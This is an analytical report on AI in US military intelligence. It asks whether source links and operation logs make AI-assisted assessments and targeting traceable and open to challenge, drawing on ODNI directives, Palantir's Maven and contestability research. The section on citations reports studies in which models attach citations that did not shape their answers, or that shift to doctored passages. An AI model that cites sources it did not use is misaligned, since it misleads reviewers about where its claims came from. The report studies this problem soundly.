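# Source links and operation logs in AI-assisted military intelligence: do they make decisions easier to check and challenge?

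## How AI enters military intelligence, and who could challenge the result

Military intelligence staffs collect information about adversaries, places and possible targets and turn it into assessments that commanders can act on. In the United States and NATO, they now use AI systems to summarise reports, answer questions in plain language, label objects in images and propose targets.

Vendors and defence ministries often say that source links and operation logs keep this work accountable. A source link connects a statement in an AI output to the document, image or database record that the system gives as support for it. An operation log is a time-stamped record of what a system and its users did: the queries, the data retrieved, the model version, the outputs, the edits and the approvals. Both features help only if somebody opens the link or reads the log and can act on what they find. It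 is unclear how often that happens, and for whom.

### From a report to a decision

*AI and expertise* (Martin), which a counterintelligence analyst published under a pen name with the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers hand over observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. A military planner cannot stand beside an enemy's missile launcher, so the service photographs it from orbit. This creates a need for checking, because the person who decides has usually not seen the evidence.

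Suppose a satellite image shows trucks beside a warehouse. An imagery analyst identifies the trucks and writes a short report. A second analyst combines that report with an intercepted phone call and older reporting, and drafts an assessment that the warehouse probably stores rockets. A reviewer checks the draft against the organisation's standards, which in the United States include formal directives on sourcing. The organisation then issues an analytic product, meaning a written assessment for commanders or policymakers. All that remains of the image in this product is half a sentence and perhaps a reference number.

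If a commander may want to strike the warehouse, staff draw on the target database, the authoritative military record of sites and their functions, from which planners develop strike targets. Target vetting is a check on whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate. A legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful, and the commander approves or refuses it. Armed forces differ in the details, and urgent strikes compress the sequence. But at nearly every handover, the next person receives less of the original evidence and more of the conclusions other people have drawn from it.

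### Where AI now enters

Decision-support systems inform or recommend a decision that a human formally takes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn from data instead of following rules that an expert wrote. The paper treats intelligence processing separately from target nomination and warns that a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. The same caution applies to source links, because a reader can compare a summary with a linked report in a minute, while a proposed target may link to an image, an intercept and a database entry, none of which is enough on its own to establish whether the target is valid.

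The most familiar use is search and summary. A source with direct knowledge told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*, March 2026) that the US military mainly used Anthropic's Claude model to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise findings and bring up relevant information. The source said people still drove the targeting process.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes image recognition, or "vision AI", as software that detects, tracks and labels items on a screen, sorting each into a category such as building, vehicle or person, provided the object is in the system's digital library. A correct label can still leave out what a commander most needs to know, such as what people use a building for.

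Target nomination combines these functions, and the best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes what an operator sees, based on Palantir's public demonstrations. The platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and suggests a weapon for each target. According to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed in a letter of 9 March 2026 that Maven become a programme of record, which brings stable long-term funding.

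Use has grown quickly since. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. These are officials' figures for output, and they don't show how many target nominations a human rejected, which would be more useful for judging the checks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has noted that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

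In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, an official told Croxton (2026) that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In principle this makes the analysis easier to trace, since one platform can log steps that used to be scattered over several.

Drafting is the newest use of AI in military intelligence, and the most discussed case is at the CIA. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that on 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. A week later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report "written without human involvement". That is a stronger claim, because a person can choose the question and sources for an AI-generated report and review it before it goes out. Neither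 outlet reported who, if anyone, reviewed this one, so Semafor's wording is best treated as unconfirmed.

Ellis's plans matter more for the chain described above. Ellis said that within a few years AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's standards for analysis, though they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Key judgments are the conclusions at the top of a product, and often the only part a busy reader takes in. Comparing drafts with standards is a large part of a reviewer's job, so AI would help both to write drafts and to check them in the first internal review. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach.

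### What Palantir promised

Palantir made an early case for operation logs in 2023, when it released a video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an organisation's private and classified data. AI News quotes the company as saying that, as operators and AI take action, "AIP generates a secure digital record of operations". Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* applies the company's phrase "crucial for mitigating significant legal, regulatory, and ethical risks" to this record. AI News instead applies the phrase to the controls over what the models can see and do, and lists the record among several capabilities essential for responsible use. The AI News version is more modest and easier to defend, because a control can stop an action that a record can only help someone examine.

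On 19 April the same year, Palantir's chief technology officer gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of five technical needs for military AI (Sankar, 2023, *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*). They included tracking where data and models came from, controlling for changes between versions of a model, and creating "a persistent and reliable audit trail to enable accountability and transparency". Sankar presented the audit trail as something the military needed and did not describe a working one.

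Sankar also gave what may be the best argument for such a trail. According to the testimony, most operational and strategic decisions rested on "a scattered assemblage of PowerPoint presentations, emails, and documents", so even a basic review of past decisions was tedious. The value of logs is better judged against those records than against an ideal archive. Still, the testimony links "audit trail" to "accountability" in a single phrase, although much has to happen before one leads to the other.

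In Palantir's 2023 video, an operator watching Eastern Europe asks the system about enemy forces near a border, sends a drone for better pictures and receives suggested responses. Engadget's reporter thought the operator did little more than agree with the system. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes similar later demonstrations. The system flags unusual activity, the analyst asks which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst then asks for courses of action, and the chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, which go to a commander for approval. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. A log of this exchange would support that claim by showing that a human gave approval, but it would not show whether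 the commander had any reason to doubt that the unit was an armoured battalion.

### Traceable is not the same as contestable

Traceability is the ability to follow a conclusion back to the data, steps and people that produced it. Contestability is the ability of a person with standing to challenge a conclusion or decision, get it reviewed and have it changed or remedied. Standing is the legal right to bring a challenge, usually because the decision affects the person bringing it.

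A complete log can make a decision traceable without giving the people it harms any way to contest it. Suppose an airstrike destroys a house, and the log holds the image, the model's label, the analyst's query, the summary, the legal adviser's note and the minute at which the commander approved the strike. An investigator with the right clearance could reconstruct the whole chain in an afternoon. The family who lived there do not know the log exists, have no right to read it, and can find no office that is required to answer them.

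People may also be able to challenge a decision but lack information about how it was made. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how the Houston school district used a statistical model to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The teachers knew about the decisions and could go to court, but they lacked information about the model because the company behind it treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued that this secrecy had violated their right to due process. Better traceability would have done much to solve this problem, provided the teachers were allowed to see the trail.

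Lyons and colleagues then take Australian administrative law, the law by which citizens challenge government decisions, as a model for what a workable challenge involves. Their list reduces to four requirements, once a person has standing:

- Notice: the person learns of the decision and of how to seek a review.
- Access: the person can obtain the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons.
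- A forum: some body has the power and the duty to review the decision.
- A remedy: that body can replace the decision, order a new one or provide redress.

Source links and operation logs relate almost entirely to access, and they provide only part of it. A link can lead to the evidence and a log can establish the order of events, but neither includes reasons unless somebody writes them down. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an opaque system, or the person using it, could easily produce a proper statement of reasons, though they think research on explaining models may help.

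People are often not told about decisions or how to challenge them, even where no military secrets are involved. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) draws on work by the AI Now Institute, a research group, which found that US states failed to tell people a decision existed, explained it poorly, or left out how to appeal. The paper also cites a survey of 519 social media users, in which 245 chose not to appeal against the removal of their posts, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. People may therefore not use an appeal process even when one exists. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) makes the related point that people need transparency partly to know they have a right to challenge a decision.

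How far this literature applies to war is debatable. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes Alfrink and colleagues, who define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its lifecycle, with a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people in control. The standard cases concern teachers, benefit claimants and social media users, whom the deciding body can identify and contact. An army cannot notify an enemy battalion of a planned strike and invite it to object, so any intervention before action has to come from inside the force. Lyons and colleagues distinguish between experts who use a system, who need to be able to question and correct it, and people affected by a decision, who need a means of appeal. Military systems might serve the experts well but give the people affected no means of appeal.

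European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, asks whether that right should extend to every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The law does not cover national security, but the same question applies to AI that supports military intelligence decisions. If people can challenge a decision only when no human was involved, even a brief human approval removes that right. Almada also warns that human intervention can introduce its own biases, so a successful challenge does not guarantee a better decision.

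The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) observes that most frameworks for responsible AI do not address contestability explicitly and treat it as part of transparency or fairness. This may be one reason the vendors' claim sounds more complete than it is.

### Who could challenge, and when

Seven kinds of challenger recur in military cases. The table shows the usual position of each, which varies a good deal with national law and the classification of the material.

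| Challenger | When | How they might see the links or log | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow analyst or reviewer | Before the product goes out | Directly, with the right clearance | The wording, the stated confidence, or whether it goes out |
| Commander | Before action | On the same system, or through staff | The decision |
| Legal adviser | Before action | By asking the staff | The advice the commander receives |
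| Inspector or review board | Afterwards | By official request | Findings and recommendations, sometimes a retraction |
| Legislature | Afterwards | Briefings, hearings, demands for documents | Laws, budgets, the public record |
| Court | Afterwards | By order, subject to claims of secrecy | A ruling, sometimes compensation or punishment |
| People harmed, or those acting for them | Afterwards | Rarely, and mostly through an official body | Nothing directly; they can ask for an inquiry or payment |

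The people who can act before a strike have the best access but the least time, and there may also be fewer of them. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If that is right, most of the colleagues who might once have questioned a target are no longer there.

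In the spring of 2026, an internal challenge to an AI-assisted intelligence report narrowly succeeded. The report had identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put reporting about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI to format the result as an official report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the error and AI's part in it.

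The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If it is accurate, the main obstacle was lack of notice rather than lack of access. Officials found the problem once they looked, but the familiar format gave readers no sign that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Readers also could not count on a common checking procedure to catch it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to experts who spoke to CNN, the US has no single set of standards for verifying AI-generated information.

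Challenges can also succeed after a report is finished, if the body making them has enough authority. On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products to be retracted or substantively revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of finished reports from the past decade and judged that these 19 fell short of standards for analysis and political independence, and an internal review agreed. The board had access to the reports, a forum for its objections and a way to get the reports corrected, but it was the president's own board, and no outsider could have ordered the same review.

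People outside government are in a much weaker position to challenge the result. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* notes that hiding capabilities is itself an advantage on the battlefield, which makes it difficult for outsiders to investigate legality and ethics. Journalists face the same difficulty. CBS News could not verify whether Claude had any part in the strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a girls' school in Iran.

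Several kinds of evidence bear on whether links and logs help any of these challengers. Written rules set out what staff must cite and record, and engineering documents describe what a link or log can prove. Measurements of citation accuracy show how often the source an AI system cites supports the statement attached to it. Evidence on whether people check the links and logs comes from controlled experiments, mostly with civilians, from the testimony of analysts and officers, and from records of actual use. Investigations of disputed strikes and other contested decisions come closest to showing what happens when someone challenges a real decision, but they are few, and secrecy limits much of what they can show.

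## What the rules require to be cited and recorded

US intelligence agencies had detailed rules on citing sources long before they used AI to draft reports. These rules are good evidence of what a reader is supposed to be able to check, but not of whether analysts comply or whether anybody opens the sources.

### Iraq and the informant called Curveball

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint US assessment, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both judgments were wrong. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to American officers, who had almost no direct access to him. He later admitted making the story up.

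A source link alone would have done little to prevent this. A reader who checked the sources for the claim would have found close to a hundred detailed reports, nearly all from the same man. The reader needed to know how many independent people had supplied the information, who had met them, and which officers had doubts.

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence. The act also required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective, draws on all available sources and follows proper methods (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). In March 2005, a presidential commission on the Iraq failure recommended that finished reports include careful sourcing that readers can easily access where security allows. ODNI issued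 its first directives on analytic standards and sourcing in 2007 and replaced both in 2015.

### Directive 203: how analysts should reason and describe sources

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to analytic products across the US intelligence agencies. Of its nine "tradecraft standards", the one closest to source links covers the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods. Under it, analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their reliability, such as a source's access, motives or possible bias, or the age of the information.

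Several of the other standards make a report easier to challenge. Analysts should separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, consider plausible alternative explanations, and acknowledge significant evidence against their view. They must also express likelihood using terms from a fixed scale. If an analyst writes that a warehouse "probably" stores rockets, the word means a likelihood of 55–80%. The analyst has to justify that range, and a link to the satellite image is not enough to do so.

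Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against these standards. ODNI issues rating criteria, runs a review across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. An analyst who thinks a product is biased or politicised can complain within their own agency, or to ODNI's analytic ombuds if the internal complaint fails or would not stay confidential. The ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but Directive 203 gives the office no power to order a retraction. The directive also describes the service as one for analysts, so a commander who doubts a report has to use other channels.

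Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, have checked whether agencies apply the directive. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined how far the armed services' intelligence centres and Cyber Command had applied the directive and trained their staff in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2023) is a one-paragraph public notice that announces a final report with one recommendation but gives no findings. Both evaluations predate the rules on citing AI, so neither can show whether analysts follow those rules.

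### Directive 206: what needs an endnote

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, in its present form since January 2015, sets the rules for citations. An analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one, including judgments, alternative views and confidence levels. The endnote gives the originator, date, classification and an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the document. If a reader who opened the source would not see why it was relevant, the analyst must explain this in the text.

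The directive also provides for two kinds of comment on source quality:

- A source descriptor is a short account of one source's strengths and weaknesses. Analysts should take it from the original report and must flag and explain any substantial change.
- A source summary statement assesses the sources as a group. It should identify which matter most to the key judgments and which of them meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

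The summary statement would have helped most with Curveball, because it can show readers that many reports come from one person. But Directive 206 requires endnotes and only "strongly encourages" a summary statement.

ODNI's 2015 directive tells the agencies to adopt, as soon as practicable, something close to a source link: a method that gives authorised readers electronic access to cited material. According to a related ODNI technical specification, one purpose of capturing citations in a standard digital form is to let the people who collect intelligence analyse how and how often others use it. This measures how often analysts cite a report, but not whether readers look at the citations.

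### Where the sourcing rules stop

Directive 206 covers only the types of product that agencies nominate, in consultation with ODNI, for a central list. A product is something that an agency's analysts create, that the agency reviews or validates, and that goes to readers outside the agency. A chatbot's answer to an analyst therefore needs no endnotes, even if it shapes what the analyst writes next. The directive's glossary lists databases as possible products, so the sourcing rules could apply to a target database, but only if the responsible agency had put that type of product on the list.

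Some listed products can go out without full sourcing. An agency can ask for an exemption where "mission critical circumstances" would consistently prevent compliance. In a crisis, or during time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, it can issue a product first and add the sources within 30 days. This is sensible for a unit under fire, but the sources may arrive after a strike based on the product.

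Readers without the right clearance see less of the sourcing. Analysts can leave out parts of an endnote that would raise the report's classification, and must remove all sourcing information from versions for public release. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), known as Directive 208, repeats that sourcing should let readers find and retrieve the sources, subject to the same rules on access.

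The retention rules are another weak point. The agency keeps the finished product, with its sourcing, as a document of record. If the product cites something that may change or disappear, such as a web page, a phone call or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record of that source for at least one year. For products with a stated time horizon, the agency instead keeps the source information for that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. The president's advisory board looked back over a decade of reports before the CIA's retractions. A similar review of AI-assisted reports could find endnotes whose sources are no longer available.

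Directive 206 tells analysts to cite the most original source that is suitable for analysis. If a chatbot summarises five intercepts, this seems to mean that the analyst should cite the intercepts. That is good practice, since the reader then sees the evidence itself. But the reader may never learn that a chatbot selected and combined the evidence, and an error at that step would be difficult to spot from the endnotes. The 2015 text was probably not written with this problem in mind.

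### Standard 206-01: citing the AI tool

ODNI addressed part of this problem in Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024. The standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and the intelligence that analysts derive from them. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. A retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts told the outlet that the new standard applies to all-source analysis as well as purely open-source reports.

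According to Pangea Research's guide to the standard, AI tools are treated as sources. Analysts must cite each tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. For a language model, these details include the version, prompt and any system-level instructions, and for image recognition they include the training data, accuracy rate and confidence threshold. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a different setting would have produced a different answer.

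The standard's own example is much simpler. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for the data company Babel Street, reproduces a sample source descriptor that names a generative AI platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The reader can see what the analyst asked for, but the descriptor is less useful for checking the answer, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt and the vendor may have since replaced the model. A reviewer would also need the output and the sources the model retrieved.

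When a data provider is not the original source, the citation should record the data's provenance (its origin and processing history) by giving the owner or creator, the place where the data is hosted, and any changes made to it. Pangea Research also describes a retention rule like the one in Directive 206. If a rapidly changing source helped shape a product's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of that source for at least one year after the product is issued.

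Chris Rasmussen, an open-source adviser at ODNI, explained the reasoning in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. He said analysts who take inferences, judgments or scores from a machine need to be able to cite them and show how the machine arrived at them. The principle would apply equally to an AI summary of secret reports, but Standard 206-01 covers open sources. For new kinds of source more generally, Directive 206 only requires agencies to bring them to ODNI, which can then consider new guidance.

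### Directive 505 and the labelling of machine-written reports

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governs AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, and ODNI later amended it to reflect the new administration's executive orders. The directive comes closer than the older ones to requiring an operation log. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, track its provenance throughout its life and enter each model in a central registry. They must also maintain traceability between a system's input data and its output "to the maximum extent practicable".

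That qualification leaves agencies a lot of discretion, because the directive does not specify which queries, outputs or approvals they must log, or how long they must keep the logs. An agency's own personnel must be able to review audit results, and the model registry is generally accessible across the intelligence community. Neither arrangement gives a court or an injured person access to the record of a particular decision.

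Directive 505 requires that agency personnel be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI recommendations and findings when appropriate, and personnel remain accountable for decisions that draw on those outputs. Expert users can therefore contest the outputs, but this depends on their having enough time and evidence to form a different view, and the directive sets no minimum for either.

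The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Such a label might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship. But "substantially influenced" is hard to apply. It surely covers a key judgment written by AI, though it is much less clear whether it covers an AI that chose which ten of a thousand reports the analyst read.

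Labels are simplest when a machine produces the whole report. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, described a standard template for products that the agency generates and sends out without human involvement. Readers who recognise the template know that a machine produced the report. But most reports will probably mix sentences drafted by AI, sentences written by people and many that both have edited. Readers who see a single label on the front page of such a report will know to be careful but not which passages to check.

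Apart from its risk-management framework, Directive 505 does not apply to unmodified AI tools that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms, provided that staff use them lawfully and within policy. Staff may still have to cite such tools under Standard 206-01.

### The case for revising Directive 203

McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, argued in a June 2024 paper written as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center that Directive 203 should address AI explicitly. McMahon examined two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, on separating evidence from judgment and on considering alternatives, and set out what a generative AI tool would have to do for an analyst to meet them. The tool would need to cite its source documents, mark exact quotations, keep facts apart from interpretation and explain why an alternative was less convincing.

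McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. An AI summary might say only that the subject drove "evasively", with a link to the report. A reader who followed the link would find the incidents described there, but "evasively" is an inference about the driver's purpose, and even an accurate citation can make it look like an observation. The tool should present it as a judgment and give the reasons for it.

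McMahon notes that the existing duty to describe "methodologies" could already include a statement of how the analyst used AI, but that analysts may not know where AI processed the material before it reached them. The paper therefore proposes new wording that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. It also recommends a standing working group and a "pre-mortem", in which one committee imagines how the agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how that tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

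The proposal is sensible but fairly limited. It deliberately covers only analysts' assessments and judgments, not the much larger volume of data that AI may have sorted or labelled beforehand. An analyst could comply fully and still base an assessment on a building that AI had mislabelled. A duty of independent judgment is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer can see whether the analyst gave reasons but not whether the analyst would have reached them without AI.

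There is also a reasonable case for leaving Directive 203 unchanged. Its standards apply to the finished product whatever tools the analyst used, so they have lasted through much technical change. ODNI has in effect taken this approach so far. Directive 203 still does not mention AI, but ODNI put AI citation into Standard 206-01 and human responsibility into Directive 505, both within about seven months of McMahon's paper. However, analysts are trained in Directive 203 every year and reviewers evaluate products against it, so they may pay less attention to a duty that appears only in other documents.

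### Military principles on traceability

Armed forces have their own AI principles, which are shorter and more general than the intelligence directives. The US Defense Department adopted five in 2020, including that its AI should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, and that its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be auditable. NATO's 2021 principles pair traceability with explainability and call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methods, sources and procedures.

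Traceability here mostly concerns the system rather than individual uses of it. An inspector might learn how engineers trained and tested an image-recognition model without learning why it marked a particular house or what the operator did next.

The table compares what the US intelligence rules and the two sets of principles call for.

| Rule | Record | Minimum retention | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
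| Directive 206 | Sourced report; copies of unstable sources | Usually one year for unstable sources | Readers with the right access |
| Standard 206-01 | Citation of AI tools; copies of fast-changing open sources | One year from issue | Readers of the product, subject to access |
| Directive 505 | Model registry, audits, links between data and output | None stated | Agency staff; the registry is open more widely |
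| US defence principle | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | None stated | "Relevant personnel" |
| NATO principle | Review methods, sources and procedures | None stated | Not stated |

Directive 505 and the two sets of principles all imply some record-keeping, but none fully specifies an operation log: what it must contain, how long it must be kept and who may read it. Other rules, such as those on official records or computer security, may still require a force to keep one. The law of armed conflict also creates duties to investigate, which are hard to carry out without records.

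Britain has gone further in turning principles into duties. Its 2022 defence principles use the word "understanding" instead of "traceability". The relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, the teams that develop, buy and operate AI must put the principles into practice, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for this. Someone inside the organisation who wants to raise a challenge therefore has a named officer to approach. But an investigator would usually need a record of each decision made with a system, as well as someone responsible for the system as a whole.

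### What changed in 2026

US policy on AI in national security changed while agencies were still putting these rules into effect. In October 2024 President Biden had issued National Security Memorandum 25, which committed the government to developing safeguards for its use of AI and protecting human rights and civil liberties (White House, 2024). EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* describes a companion framework on governance and risk management that prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps for agencies.

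President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance", according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). This very likely includes the 2024 framework, so the framework is best treated as no longer in force.

The change puts part of Directive 505 in doubt, because the directive takes its minimum risk practices and impact assessments from the two 2024 documents. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes Directive 505, under a notice that policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The directive's provisions on labelling, audits and traceability are in its own text, so they are more secure, at least until the review ends.

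The new memorandum also refers to accountability, but in a different sense from Palantir's "audit trail". *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a White House statement promising "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command" and annual reviews of AI guidance. According to Edwards's summary, the accountability pillar prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and protects privacy and civil liberties. A chain of command makes officers answerable to their superiors and ultimately to the president, but it does not in itself give anyone outside it a way to challenge a decision.

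Observers disagree about the direction of the policy. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers the memorandum alongside an executive order on AI security from the same week. He sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. Both could be right, since a government can become more careful about the security of AI models while requiring less of the agencies that use them.

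Meanwhile, commercial AI has moved further into classified work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. If a vendor holds the details of a model's training or version history, a military log can record which model answered a question but may contain little information about that model.

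Congress has put some requirements for the intelligence agencies into law, so a presidential memorandum cannot rescind them. Under section 3334m of Title 50 of the US Code, as PolicyRisk summarises it, the agencies' AI policies must cover audit documentation, documentation of third-party tools, and the tracking of linked systems when a model changes. Because the law works through these policies, what an investigator can later find in a log depends heavily on how the agencies write them.

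## How source links and secure logs work, and what each can prove

Source links in AI answers usually depend on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to give a model information missing from its training data. Intelligence is an obvious use, since a commercial model's training data does not include classified reports or messages intercepted after training ended.

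### From documents to an answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes how software prepares documents before anyone asks a question. The software splits each document into short passages, called chunks, and turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into an embedding too and fetches the nearest chunks, perhaps five. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those chunks.

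Evidence can be lost at each step. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The trucks carried rockets, according to a driver who did not see the cargo." If the software cuts the text after "rockets", the first chunk looks like a firm statement, and the model may never receive the second. Some newer methods cut where the subject changes instead of at a fixed length, but they usually need an extra pass through the whole collection. Because splitting can even destroy the answer, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests several chunk sizes and checks whether the correct answer is still intact before the search begins.

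The search may match exact words or meanings. An exact-word search for "rockets" would miss an intercept in which the speakers mention only "the long pipes". Some systems have a language model invent a likely answer and then look for text that resembles it, because documents tend to look more like answers than questions. This is a little worrying in intelligence work, because if the invented answer is that the warehouse stores rockets, the search will favour reports about rockets. Tang and colleagues point out that a mistake in preparing the question leads only to a weaker answer, "with no trace of where it was lost".

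In older systems, the designer fixes the order of these steps. In newer "agentic" systems, the model determines whether to search, what to search for and how many times. Two analysts who ask the same question may get answers based on different searches, which is a good reason to log the searches as well as the answers.

### How a citation gets attached

A system can add citations while it writes or afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. In generation-time citation, the model produces source markers along with the text. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the answer first, then finds or checks a source for each statement. In tests that mostly used one small model, post-hoc methods generally cited more of the relevant sources, while generation-time methods were more precise when the task was to verify single claims.

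Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation where the stakes are high, which makes sense if the aim is to give readers something to check. But a second pass, made after the answer is written, can find a document that agrees with a statement even if that document had no part in producing it. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "post-hoc" differently, for methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns. These methods take more computing but try to identify what influenced the answer, so a buyer should ask which kind a vendor is offering.

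Palantir's *Citations*, part of the documentation for its AI platform, describes how a model cites sources while generating its answer. The platform instructs the model to write a source's identifier between special tags, which the interface turns into a link. For some tools and custom searches, citations appear only if the application's builder asks the model for them, and a setting can turn citations off. A link to a PDF opens at the first page unless the model has also supplied a page number, so a reader may have to search a long report for one sentence. The documentation covers the general product, and a military installation may have different settings.

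A citation is supported if the source contains what the linked statement claims, and faithful if the model used that source to produce the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model can answer from its training and then add a correct citation that had no influence on the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can stop matching the evidence behind its answer. In one case, a small model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

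Between 9% and 15% of the model's citations moved to the doctored passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and about 3% did on a fourth set based on web pages. Three related models with extra training in searching for correct answers did no better overall. The test is indirect because it shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not what the model used the first time. Larger models may behave differently.

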